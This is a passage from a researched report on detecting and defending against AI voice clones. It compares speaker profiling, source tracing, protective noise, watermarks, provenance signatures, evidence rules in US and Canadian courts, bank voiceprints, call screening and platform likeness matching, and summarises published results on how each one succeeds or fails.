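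*Profiling the Voice* (2026) describes a later system that came closer to practical use. It models the range of ways a person pronounces each phoneme and combines this profile with an ordinary speaker embedding. The tests used famous speakers of English and Chinese. The Chinese fakes came from five zero-shot systems, including F5-TTS, each given one genuine clip to copy. With the same underlying speech model, adding the profile cut the EER from 14.0% to 7.2% in English and from 21.1% to 11.4% in Chinese. Each Chinese speaker's profile used an average of about 34 genuine clips, or roughly four minutes of speech.

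This approach suits politicians targeted by fake clips, because they have years of genuine public recordings and their opponents may use any generator. It compares a clip only with the person supposedly speaking, so protecting more people does not add false matches the way it does with a blocked-voice list.

Ordinary people are harder to protect with voice profiles. Someone has to collect the recordings, build the profile and store it safely, and a scam call may contain only a few seconds of speech. Illness, age or a different microphone can also make a genuine speaker's voice differ from an old profile.

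### Tracing a clip to its generator

Generators leave different traces, so a classifier can learn to tell their output apart. Pindrop used this kind of analysis, called source tracing, to link the Biden robocall to ElevenLabs. Source tracing is more recent than ordinary detection, and its main difficulty is that new generators keep appearing. A classifier trained on 20 systems will attribute every clip to one of those 20 unless it has a "none of these" option. Researchers are working on classifiers with that option, and on tools that test whether two clips came from the same generator, even an unknown one. Comparing clips this way could help police connect scam calls that had seemed unrelated.

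Correctly identifying the system that generated cloned speech does not identify the person who used it, so this helps investigators most when the system is a hosted service with account records. Where the provider adds a watermark, reading it is a more direct way to identify the system.

### When clones are rare

A detector that is right 95% of the time can still be wrong in almost every alarm it raises, because most speech is genuine. Suppose that 1 call in 1,000 uses a cloned voice, and that the detector misses 5% of clones and flags 5% of real callers. In 100,000 calls:

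- 100 are clones, and the detector catches 95 of them
- 99,900 are genuine, and the detector flags 4,995 of them

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are correct, or 1.9%. In general, if p is the share of calls that are cloned, m the share of clones missed and f the share of real calls flagged, then:

share of alarms that are correct = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

The next table applies this formula to error rates from the Podonos test, again assuming 1 clone in 1,000 calls. The results overstate how well detection would work on phone calls, because the test clips were cleaner.

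| Detector | Real clips flagged | Fakes missed | Alarms that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS | 0.1% | 0.0% | about 50% |
| deetech.ai | 0.4% | 0.4% | 20% |
| Corsound AI | 1.0% | 23.1% | 7% |
| Pindrop | 6.2% | 3.7% | 1.5% |

When clones are rare, false alarms matter most. Corsound missed almost a quarter of the fakes, but its alarms would be right more often than Pindrop's because it flagged fewer real clips. The figure for ARCAS is uncertain because it depends on two or three false alarms in 2,262 real clips.

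Requiring two detectors to agree works best when they make different mistakes. If each erred 5% of the time and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch about 90 of the 100 clones and flag only 250 genuine calls, so 27% of alarms would be correct. But Wang, Delgado and colleagues found that leading detectors increasingly share the same basic design, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

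Müller and Choong suggest passing uncertain clips to a person, but their results show a limit to this. Their detector correctly classified 94.5% of clips overall but only 83.7% of those from models that predict audio codes, and people also found speech from those models harder to judge than speech from most others.

The same detector is far more useful on clips someone already has reason to doubt. If half the celebrity advertisements that users report to a platform are fake and the detector has 5% error rates, 95% of the ones it flags are fake.

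## Can signals hidden in audio prevent or expose cloning?

Ordinary detectors look for traces that a speech generator leaves by accident. People can also hide signals in audio on purpose. They can add protective noise to a speaker's recording before publication to prevent cloning, or add a watermark to generated speech to expose it. Determined people can defeat both, but a watermark still exposes generated speech if nobody tries to remove it.

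### How protective noise misleads a model

If a system clones a voice from a speaker embedding, a wrong embedding produces the wrong voice. Software can calculate how a tiny change at each instant of a recording would alter the embedding. Protective noise combines tens of thousands of these changes, all of which shift the embedding in the same direction.

Faint noise can be enough because many tiny changes add up when they all move a result in the same direction. In an invented example, a three-second clip has 16,000 samples (measurements of the sound) per second, or 48,000 in total. Suppose one number in the embedding is a weighted sum of these samples, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each sample by 0.001 in the direction that raises the sum increases it by 48,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.48. Random noise of the same size typically changes the sum by only √48,000 × 0.01 × 0.001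 ≈ 0.002, because most of the changes cancel out.

Yu, Zhai and Zhang (2023), in *AntiFake*, turned this idea into a tool for people who post recordings online. For a recording x, their software looks for the noise δ that maximises

D(g(x + δ), g(x)) − αM(δ)

Here g is the speaker encoder, D is the distance between two embeddings, M measures how audible the noise is, and α sets how much protection to give up for quieter noise. M gives the most weight to noise at the frequencies people hear best.

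The user can't know which model a cloner will choose, so AntiFake's noise has to mislead four different encoders at once, in the hope that it will mislead others too. Pushing an embedding as far as possible can make the clone silent or turn it into a whistle, which would alert the cloner. AntiFake can instead push the embedding towards another real person's, so the clone sounds natural but has the wrong voice. In tests on five cloning systems, including ElevenLabs, Yu and colleagues reported a protection rate above 95%.

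### Making the clone useless in any voice

AntiFake relies on misleading a speaker encoder, but VALL-E and similar models don't have one. In *Challenges in Protection against Deepfakes in Speech*, Pal, Juvela and colleagues identify this variety of designs as a major obstacle to protective noise that works on every model.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSpeech*, aimed at the generated speech instead of the embedding. They used a complete text-to-speech model as a stand-in for whatever the cloner might use. Their software adjusts the recording to reduce three quantities:

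- the difference between the stand-in's output and the protected recording
- the difference between that output and random noise
- the audible change to the original recording

The first makes the recording easier for the model to reproduce. A model learns from its errors during training, so it learns little from a recording that it already reproduces well. The second pushes the output towards hiss, which would make the clone useless even to a scammer who doesn't care whose voice it has.

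SafeSpeech worked well in its designers' tests. The stand-in model's word error rate (WER) was 99.6% after training on protected recordings, compared with 24.0% after training on clean ones. The protection also transferred to models that clone from a single clip. Average speaker similarity (SIM) fell from 0.885 to 0.094 on F5-TTS, but it was still 0.301 on FishSpeech, above the 0.25 threshold that Zhang and colleagues use for a successful clone.

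The protection is audible. Eighty listeners rated the protected recordings an average of 3.19 for naturalness on a scale from 0 to 5, though in 98% of their answers they recognised the speaker as the same person as in the original. This quality may be acceptable for a holiday video, but a voice actor could hardly send such a recording to a client.

### Cleaning a protected recording

A cloner can try to remove the protective noise before using the clip. The most effective methods use generative models that have learned what natural speech sounds like. These models rebuild the recording as ordinary speech, which removes much of the noise because it doesn't resemble natural speech.

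In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested AntiFake and two similar methods, AttackVC and VoiceGuard, against six cloning tools. They began with 739 clones that at least one of two speaker-verification systems had accepted as the real person. They then remade the clones from protected recordings, and again after cleaning those recordings. The ranges below cover the two verification systems.

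| Protection | Clones accepted, protected recordings | Clones accepted, cleaned recordings |
|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15–16% | 66–76% |
| AttackVC | 11% | 75–86% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% | 72–83% |

The two systems accepted 71% and 82% of the clones made from cleaned recordings, averaged over all three methods. Twenty listeners also found that these clones sounded more like the real speaker than clones made from the protected recordings.

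Even before the cleaning, AntiFake protected less well against OpenVoice and SeedVC, two newer tools that its noise was not tuned for. The systems accepted 33% to 46% of the clones these tools made, so AntiFake's original result of more than 95% did not carry over to them.

*VocalBridge* (Abbasihafshejani, Sakib and Jadliwala, 2026) tested five kinds of protection, including SafeSpeech, with six cloning tools and three verification systems. It counted only clones that the systems had rejected, whether because of the protection or for another reason, and measured how many passed after cleaning. On average, 45.0% passed for AttackVC, 31.7% for AntiFake and 28.9% for SafeSpeech, with the other two methods in between.

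These rates look lower than those in De-AntiFake, but the two aren't directly comparable because De-AntiFake started with clones that worked when made from clean recordings, whereas the VocalBridge measure can include clones that would have failed anyway. The rates also depend on the verification system. For SafeSpeech, the most accurate of the three systems accepted about 16% of the previously rejected clones, while the least accurate accepted about 47%. SafeSpeech therefore still offers some protection, but a cloner can make many clones and keep the best. If each had a 29% chance of passing and the chances were independent, at least one of five would pass 82% of the time (1 − 0.71^5).

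To test whether protective noise can be designed to survive a known cleaning method, both teams gave the protection software access to the inner workings of their cleaning models. With De-AntiFake, one verification system still accepted more than 80% of the clones, and with VocalBridge the figure stayed above 75%. Noise unfamiliar to the cleaning model did not reliably help either. Abbasihafshejani and colleagues trained a version of their model on noise from just one protection method. It restored clones almost as well as the full version for AttackVC and another method, but less well for AntiFake and SafeSpeech.

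Cloners also gain an advantage over time, because the protective noise in a published recording stays the same while the software that removes it keeps improving. A recording that is safe now may be possible to clone next year.

In 2023 Ning Zhang, one of AntiFake's inventors, predicted in WashU Engineering's *Defending your voice against deepfakes* that the strategy would "continue to be effective", even if the engineering had to change. Newer designs are faster. *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) describes a method that takes one to four seconds per clip, compared with 38 to 58 seconds for AntiFake's slowest tested setting. The method also kept its rejection rate above 91% after four simple clean-up operations, such as filtering. But SafeSpeech had also withstood simple operations, and the generative methods are harder to withstand.

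### The recordings that noise cannot protect

Protective noise does nothing for recordings that are already public, so someone who protects every new video gains little if an old interview is still online. Other people can also create unprotected clips, for example by posting a conference talk or recording a victim who answers the phone.

The people most likely to benefit are therefore those with almost no public recordings of their voice, such as children whose parents are about to post a first video. Keeping the video private would protect them more reliably.

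### Training a watermark and its detector together

San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, describe AudioSeal, a watermark developed at Meta. It consists of two neural networks, a generator that produces the watermark and a detector that looks for it. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The generator receives a second of speech and produces a faint signal of the same length, which the software adds to the speech.
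2. The software replaces some stretches of the marked audio with silence or unmarked speech.
3. It alters the result, for example by adding noise or an echo, compressing it or changing its speed.
4. The detector estimates, for each of the 16,000 samples, how likely it is that the watermark is present.
5. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the detector's mistakes and make the watermark harder to hear.

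The generator learns to put the signal where louder speech at a similar frequency hides it. Listeners rated the quality of marked speech 77.1 out of 100, close to the 80.5 they gave the originals.

The second step trains the detector to locate the watermark as well as detect it. When only one second of a ten-second clip was watermarked, the detector identified that second almost exactly. It could therefore expose a few cloned words inside a genuine speech.

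### What the provider can learn

AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message, enough for 65,536 labels. A provider could assign a label to each version of its model or to each customer, and later read the label from a suspicious clip. A customer's label could lead investigators to the account that made the clip.

The label is less reliable than the watermark. San Roman and colleagues tested attribution on clips edited in various ways, with 10,000 possible labels. The software found the watermark and identified the right label in 56.4% of the clips. Where it found a watermark, the label was wrong in 11.8% of clips. A provider could use a match to decide which account to examine, but should not accuse a customer on a match alone.

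A watermark can keep false alarms very rare because genuine speech would not normally contain it. AudioSeal made no errors in San Roman and colleagues' tests on unedited audio.

However, anyone who obtains the detector can use it to work out how to hide the watermark. When San Roman and colleagues tried this, detection errors rose by around 80% while the audio still sounded good. They therefore advise keeping the detector's weights secret. But then a listener with a suspicious clip has to ask the provider to check it, or several providers if the source is unknown.

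### How watermarks perform in robustness tests

AudioSeal's detector classified 96% of clips correctly on average across 15 conditions, compared with 85% for WavMark, an older watermark. Its accuracy was 100% after MP3 compression but 61% after one kind of frequency filter. These results depend heavily on how strong each alteration is. *P2Mark* (2025) found that AudioSeal performed poorly against white noise and a filter that removes high frequencies, while AudioSeal's designers had measured 91% accuracy with white noise and 99% with the same kind of filter.

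Independent tests have covered many more alterations. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested nine watermarking schemes for speech and music on more than 200,000 marked clips. They used 22 types of alteration in 109 settings, which fall into three groups:

- changes to the signal, such as noise and compression
- playing the audio aloud and recording it again
- processing by AI, including voice conversion

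None of the nine watermarking schemes survived every alteration that Wen and colleagues tested. Eight alterations that no previous test had used were highly effective against all nine. Wen and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew nothing about how the watermark worked, so keeping the detector secret would not have prevented these failures. None of the schemes' designers had claimed that their watermark would survive re-recording.

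Ordinary speech software can also erase watermarks. *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (2025) reports that neural noise removal and heavy compression by speech codecs cut detection of every tested watermark to near zero, even when the detector was allowed to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked clips. AudioSeal had scored 98% with the neural codec Encodec, but that test was probably easy because AudioSeal's own networks are based on Encodec's design. Phone and meeting apps could unintentionally remove watermarks if they adopt neural codecs more widely.

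Tests from 2026 show that removal need not ruin the recording:

- Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SweepMark*, removed four kinds of watermark with average success rates of 92% and 96% on two collections of speech. Speech recognition showed that the words were largely intact, and the quality was better overall than after the competing attacks they tested.
- *How Fragile Is Your Watermark?* (2026) reports removing AudioSeal's detection signal and erasing the messages of three other watermarks, all with high scores on automatic measures of audio quality. VoiceMark, which hides its signal in a model's internal representation of the speech, was among the few that resisted.
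- *The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks under Speech Enhancement* (2026) found that software that rebuilds speech with a language model was the most effective kind of speech enhancement at removing watermarks.

VoiceMark's result suggests that it matters where a watermark's signal is hidden, but VoiceMark has withstood attacks from only one study. Designers of protective noise also reported good results before someone built a stronger method for removing the noise.

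Speakers can also watermark their own recordings, hoping that a model trained on them will reproduce the mark in its clones. Some watermarks are designed to survive this training. Ding and colleagues tested two of these by removing the marks from recordings and then training three text-to-speech systems on the recordings. The resulting clones usually had no watermark.

### Forged and missing watermarks

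A watermark shows that someone ran audio through a watermark generator, not that the speech is synthetic. AudioSeal's generator will mark any audio, including a genuine recording. A politician recorded saying something damaging could have the recording watermarked and present the marked copy as proof that it was faked. San Roman and colleagues warn that people could also mark large numbers of genuine clips to overwhelm a detection system.

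A provider could reduce the risk of forged watermarks by keeping a fingerprint of each clip it generates. If a watermarked clip matched none of the fingerprints, the provider would have reason to suspect a forgery. But the fingerprints would have to still match after a clip was compressed or edited, and the provider would have to store information about everything its customers make.

The opposite problem, a missing watermark, is far more common. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) calls AudioSeal a "post-hoc" method, meaning it marks speech after another model has generated it. Someone who runs an open-weight model can skip that step. P2Mark builds the watermark into the speech model's weights, so there is no separate step to skip. It withstands ordinary edits about as well as AudioSeal, but a user can still process the output afterwards or choose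 a model without a watermark.

The EU's marking duty will not fill this gap while unmarked models remain available, so the absence of a watermark is weak evidence that speech is real. Suppose an investigator receives 100 clones and 100 genuine recordings. If 70% of the clones come from services that mark their output, and 80% of those marks are still readable, then 56 clones carry a readable watermark. Of the 144 clips without a readable watermark, 44 are clones. Finding no watermark therefore lowers the chance that a clip is fake from 50% to 31%.

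### Signed provenance records

A provenance record accompanies an audio file and can list who made it, when, and with what software. The publisher calculates a cryptographic hash of the audio and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the signature is genuine and nobody has changed the audio since.

Signed records have nearly the opposite strengths to watermarks, since they are very hard to forge without the secret key but very easy to lose. Wen and colleagues note that ordinary audio processing can strip such added data from a file. Re-recording the audio as it plays aloud creates a new file without the signed record, and a phone call delivers sound without any file.

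Signed provenance records are better at proving that a recording is authentic than at exposing a clone. A politician's office could sign every speech it publishes, so that journalists could compare a disputed clip with the signed original. This would not help with a clip of supposedly private remarks, because there would be no signed original. A signature also shows only who signed the file and whether it has changed since, so a dishonest publisher can sign a clone as easily as a real recording.

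### Is it enough to catch careless users?

Supporters of watermarks reply that a safeguard does not have to stop everyone. *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow*, despite its results, accepts that an imperfect watermark can still detect and deter misuse. Most people who use a hosted service have no reason to remove a watermark, and some wrongdoers will not know it is there or bother to remove it.

The New Hampshire robocall supports this view, because the magician cloned President Biden's voice with a commercial service. A readable watermark with an account label could have identified the magician's account, not just ElevenLabs' software. San Roman and colleagues cite the same case as one where a watermark could help platforms act quickly. But the watermark would have had to survive a phone line, and their tests included filtering similar to a phone line's but no real calls.

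This argument is strongest for honest businesses and impulsive misuse. An advertising agency that has licensed an actor's voice will leave the watermark in place, and so may someone who posts a fake clip as a joke. The argument is weaker for organised fraud, because a gang that makes thousands of calls will find it worth the effort to look for an unmarked model that it can keep using.

Watermarks are easy enough to use that even these limited benefits justify them. AudioSeal adds its mark automatically, with little effect on the sound, and speakers don't have to do anything or provide voiceprints. It also covers everyone whose voice a participating service might clone, so protecting more people takes no extra effort. The main danger is that people will treat unmarked speech as genuine. Platforms that label speech when they detect a watermark should therefore avoid adding a reassuring label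 when they detect none.

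## Are forensic findings usable in court, during calls and on platforms?

A forensic examiner may have weeks to study a recording before a trial, while someone who answers a scam call has seconds. A platform has more time than that, but it receives so many uploads that software has to check most of them without human review. Audio quality and the consequences of a mistake also differ across the three settings.

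| | Court | Phone call | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Weeks or months | Seconds or minutes | Minutes to days |
| Audio | At best the original file, often a compressed copy | Live, compressed and narrow in frequency | Compressed and edited, often with music |
| Cost of calling real speech fake | A judge or jury ignores true evidence | A bank turns away a customer, or people learn to ignore warnings | A lawful video disappears |
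| Cost of missing a clone | A verdict rests on a fabrication | The victim sends money | The clip keeps spreading |

### How a recording becomes evidence

In a US federal court, anyone who wants to play a recording must first authenticate it, which means showing that it is what they say it is. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard. The judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the recording genuine, and the jury then decides whether it is. According to the National Law Review, traditional ways to meet the standard include testimony from a witness with knowledge, comparison with an item already shown to be authentic, and distinctive characteristics.

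Rule 901 also accepts the opinion of someone who knows the speaker's voice. A woman could therefore authenticate a recording of her brother by saying she recognises him, but a good clone would sound like him too. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) describes a forthcoming article arguing that the rules rest on an unstated assumption that judges and jurors can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough for the process to work. The listening tests by Barrington and colleagues give good reason to doubt that assumption for voices.

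Evidence from outside the recording is often more useful. The original file on the phone that recorded it, the phone company's call records or a second recording of the same conversation can support or undermine a clip, regardless of how the clip sounds.

A Maryland case shows how audio analysis and account records can work together. In January 2024 a recording circulated in which the principal of Pikesville High School seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. An analyst working with the FBI found traces of AI generation and background noise added afterwards. The audio could not show who had made the clip, but records of the email account that first sent it led detectives to the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien. In 2025 Darien accepted a plea deal with a four-month jail sentence.

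### Two proposed federal rules

Neither proposed federal rule on AI evidence is in force. The committee of judges and lawyers that drafts the rules has a working version of Rule 901(c), which covers recordings that one side calls deepfakes, and a revised version of Rule 707, which covers the output of AI tools.

**Rule 901(c)** would work in two steps, according to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* by the committee's chair, Furman (2026). Suppose a mother in a lawsuit offers a recording of the father threatening her, and he says she cloned his voice.

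1. The father must produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone used generative AI to fabricate the recording. His word alone is not enough, but phone records showing that no call took place might be.
2. If he succeeds, the mother must convince the judge that the recording is more likely than not authentic. Her testimony that she knows his voice would not ordinarily be enough, because a person can sincerely mistake a clone for the real thing.

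The first step protects people with genuine recordings from having to prove that each one is authentic. But it could also defeat a poor litigant who correctly suspects a recording is fake, has no other evidence and can't afford an examiner.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to propose Rule 901(c) for now but to keep a draft ready. One reason was a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of the 931 judges surveyed, or 1.6%, had faced a deepfake challenge. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* says the survey also suggests that an unsupported claim that evidence is a deepfake already fails in most federal courtrooms.

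The survey counts the challenges that judges noticed, so it provides little information about fabrications that nobody challenged. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal indictment in Texas that rested on fabricated audiovisual material from an informant. The government later dropped the case, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI produced the material, and the public record contains no sign that a forensic examination exposed the fabrication.

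**Rule 707** would apply Rule 702's requirements of reliable methods and sufficient data to detector results presented without an expert witness. Rule 702 already covers an expert who relies on a detector, but it may not cover a technician who merely ran the detector and shows the jury a printout labelling a recording "98% synthetic". The revised draft of Rule 707 would normally require an expert as well.

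Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider whether the tool has been validated in circumstances like those of the case, whether independent bodies have evaluated it and whether the result can be reproduced. Under these tests, a detector that had done well only on clean studio speech would be a poor basis for a finding about a voicemail.

The US Justice Department opposed the earlier version that the committee published for comment, calling the rule premature in its submission to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). The department argued that independent validation is meaningless in forensic science because each laboratory has to test a tool with its own equipment and staff. Courts should want both local and independent tests. A detector's performance does depend on local conditions, as the department says, but outside tests have revealed failures that a buyer could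 not have guessed. For example, one commercial detector wrongly flagged more than half the real clips it accepted.

Andrea Roth, the law professor who first suggested the rule, replied to critics that it would only stop parties from escaping the usual scrutiny by leaving out the expert. That aim seems modest, and voice detectors are a good example of why it matters.

Progress on proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 has been slow. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the rule for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. A year later it held back the revised draft, which would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* later reported that officials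 were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

### How strong is the evidence?

An examiner who tells a jury that a recording is "91% likely to be fake" has gone too far, because that probability depends partly on evidence that has nothing to do with the sound. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommends that examiners report a likelihood ratio instead. It compares how probable the finding would be under two competing explanations:

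likelihood ratio = P(finding, if the recording is a clone) / P(finding, if the recording is genuine)

Suppose an examiner runs a detector on a disputed voicemail, then on 1,000 clones and 1,000 genuine recordings of similar quality. Of these, 800 clones and 20 genuine recordings get a score like the voicemail's. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.02 = 40, so the score is 40 times as probable if the voicemail is a clone as if it is genuine.

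That does not make the voicemail 40 times as likely to be a clone as to be genuine. The judge or jury has to combine the ratio with the other evidence:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

If the other evidence puts the odds of a clone at 1 to 4 (20%), the examiner's finding raises them to 10 to 1 (91%). If the odds were only 1 to 100, because several people remember leaving or hearing the message, the same finding raises them to 0.4 to 1 (29%).

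The choice of test recordings can change the ratio a lot. If the voicemail had passed through a bad phone line and 200 of 1,000 similar genuine recordings got the same score, the ratio would drop from 40 to 4. The number of recordings also limits how strong a claim the examiner can make. If none of the 1,000 genuine recordings scored like the voicemail, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. The tests would then support a ratio of about 267 (0.8 / 0.003), not the infinite ratio that dividing by zero would suggest.

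### Proving that a voice is synthetic does not prove whom it imitates

A detector can help when a politician disowns a recording, because the dispute is over whether the recording is real, not whose voice it resembles. It adds nothing in a voice actor's lawsuit if both sides agree that the voice is synthetic, as they often do.

Ordinary forensic voice comparison does not quite fit the actor's case either, because it tests whether the same person spoke in two recordings, and nobody spoke the words in a clone. The useful comparison is between the claim that the company imitated the plaintiff's voice and the claim that it used the voice of someone else who happens to sound similar.

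For this purpose, the examiner needs to know how close the resemblance is and how unusual. Suppose only 1 in 200 comparable narrators would match the synthetic voice as closely as the plaintiff does. If 10,000 such narrators are working, about 50 of them would match equally well. The likeness alone can't single out the plaintiff, so the company's records of how it made the voice still matter.

A measurement of the audio also cannot show whether listeners recognise the plaintiff. A clone could get a mediocre similarity score and still fool the plaintiff's audience because it copied a familiar rhythm or catchphrase.

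### When people call a real recording fake

As people learn about cloning, it becomes easier to deny a genuine recording. Lawyers call this the "liar's dividend". In 2023 Tesla's lawyers, defending a lawsuit over a fatal crash, declined to confirm that Elon Musk had made certain recorded statements about the company's driver-assistance system, arguing that he was a frequent target of deepfakes. A California judge called the argument "deeply troubling" because it would let any famous person avoid responsibility for what they had said in public.

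Courts already have ways to deal with baseless claims that evidence is fake. Furman cites *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), in which a defence lawyer told the jury without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The jury found for the defence, and the judge overturned the verdict. In another case Furman cites, an appeals court upheld a trial judge's refusal to let a defendant demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case.

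The Canadian Judicial Council's guidance similarly warns judges against accepting a claim of fakery just because the technology exists, and against dismissing it out of hand, according to *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026). It refers to *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026) reports that Canadian lawyers expect more fake evidence and more false accusations of fakery. Ontario is drafting rules on AI-generated evidence in civil cases, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

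These safeguards depend on a judge who can demand reasons. A politician can call a genuine recording fake at a press conference without having to give reasons, and supporters may hear only that denial before an election.

### Screening calls as they happen

Software that checks for cloned voices during a call has only a few seconds of poor audio to work with. There is little independent evidence of how accurate it is on real calls, and laboratory scores are a weak substitute because genuine callers far outnumber clones in practice.

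A bank can tolerate more false alarms than a family can. Its call centre can respond to a warning by asking another security question or sending a confirmation to the customer's app, which delays a genuine customer by a minute. A family member who gets a false warning during a real emergency may hang up on someone who needs help. The best field test would check which callers were genuine in a random sample of a bank's calls, flagged or not, and add every fraud that customers later reported.

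Phone companies mostly check the number, not the voice. US carriers use a system called STIR/SHAKEN, in which the caller's carrier digitally signs a call to vouch for the number it displays. This makes it harder to display someone else's number, as Kramer did in New Hampshire, but scammers can still call from their own numbers. Some carriers also check the voice. In 2025 LG Uplus, in South Korea, added a detector for synthetic voices to its calling app.

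Google took another approach with Scam Detection, which it introduced on Pixel phones in late 2024. When the feature is on, a model on the phone monitors the conversation and warns the user about patterns typical of fraud, such as an urgent request to move money. Because it doesn't rely on recognising a cloned voice, better clones won't defeat it, and it would also work against a human actor. But it may also flag a call from a real relative in trouble who urgently asks for money.

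### Does a voiceprint still protect a bank account?

Some banks let customers identify themselves by voice. The bank stores a speaker embedding when the customer enrols and compares it with the caller's voice on later calls. A good clone can pass this check.

In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used an AI clone of his own voice to get into his account at Lloyds Bank in Britain. The bank's system also asked for his date of birth, which a thief could often find. That same year, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo in Canada measured how often such attacks work. Against Amazon Connect, a commercial call-centre service, their method succeeded in 10% of single four-second attempts and in over 40% of cases within 30 seconds. Against some weaker systems it succeeded 99% of the time within six attempts.

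Companies have updated their products since then, so these rates do not describe any bank today. But clones have also improved, and the verification system in the 2026 study described earlier still accepted many of them. So a voice match is no longer enough to authorise a payment, and customers can't replace a cloned voice as they would a stolen password. A match can still be one signal among several, for example to decide which callers get extra questions.

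### Checks that do not depend on the sound

The simplest defence against a call that uses a relative's cloned voice is to hang up and call the relative on a saved number. A scammer can fake the number shown on an incoming call, but that does not redirect a call made to the real number. The check fails if the relative doesn't answer, and scammers often claim in advance that the phone is broken or the police have taken it. It can then help to call another family member who may know where the relative is.

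Since 2024, the FBI has advised families to agree on a secret word or phrase. This works no matter how good the clone is, as long as the family has not posted the word online and everyone remembers it under stress. The person who receives the call must ask for the word without giving a hint.

Asking a caller about a shared experience can reveal an impostor without any preparation. In 2024 a Ferrari executive received calls from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and had his southern Italian accent. The caller wanted help with a secret deal. When the executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

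These checks cost nothing, raise no privacy problem and protect any number of people, but a frightened person has to remember to use them. A bank can make the check routine by delaying an unusual transfer until the customer has called someone back.

### How platforms match a likeness

YouTube's likeness detection reverses the usual way of removing fakes, in which the victim has to find each one. It works in four stages:

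1. **Enrolment.** The person proves who they are and supplies a sample of their face. When YouTube launched the tool for members of its Partner Program in October 2025, it asked for an identity document and a short selfie video.
2. **Matching.** Software compares new uploads with the enrolled faces.
3. **Review.** The person looks through the matches and decides which ones to object to.
4. **Removal.** The person asks YouTube to take a video down. According to Rijo (2026), in *Likeness detection*, the system can now also block matches.

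Matching a face does not show that a video is fake. At the launch, YouTube warned users that the results might include genuine clips of them, even from their own channels. Such mistakes do little harm at the review stage, because the person can ignore a wrong match. They do more harm when they lead to blocking, because that affects the uploader.

**Voices.** YouTube's likeness detection tool at first matched only faces. In September 2026, YouTube added voice as an extra layer to make matches more accurate (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*). If voice is used only to support a face match, a cloned voice narrating over a still picture could escape detection.

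On 4 December 2026 YouTube began introducing a separate tool for singing. According to *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026), it scans YouTube for AI-generated content that simulates a participating artist's voice, and the artist can request removal or leave the content up. *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026) also covers the launch. The tool has to identify both whose voice is in a recording and whether AI produced it. If it misidentifies the voice, it could flag another singer's AI track, and if it mistakes human singing for AI, it could flag the artist's own concert recording or a human tribute act.

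The singing tool is open to artists and their representatives. It would help a singer whose voice turns up in fake songs, but not an actor like Kenjiro Tsuda, who objected to spoken narration. People outside these programmes can still file a privacy complaint, but they have to find the video first. YouTube has accepted these complaints since 2024 for AI content that imitates someone's face or voice.

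Other platforms have also concentrated on faces. In 2024 Meta began comparing faces in suspected scam advertisements with celebrities' profile pictures. This helps against a fake video endorsement but not against one that uses only a cloned voice.

Even a small error rate produces many mistakes on a platform as large as YouTube, which said in 2025 that people upload more than 20 million videos a day. If the software wrongly linked one in 100,000 of them to an enrolled person, it would make about 200 wrong matches a day, and the number would rise as more people enrolled.

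Uploaders can contest a block. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, reports that a blocked video does not count as a strike, the penalty that can eventually close a channel. Unlike some copyright claims, a likeness claim gives the claimant no option to leave the video up and share its revenue.

YouTube's older copyright-matching system, Content ID, shows what useful appeal data would look like. In the first half of 2021 it produced about 722 million claims. Uploaders disputed 3.7 million of them, or 0.5%, and won 60% of those disputes. Some of the undisputed claims may also have been wrong, because many uploaders may not have thought a dispute worth the trouble. Likeness claims need the same figures, separately for faces and voices, along with an independent check on a random sample of blocked videos that nobody disputed. Satire should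 be counted separately, since a correct match to a politician's voice can still lead to a wrong removal.
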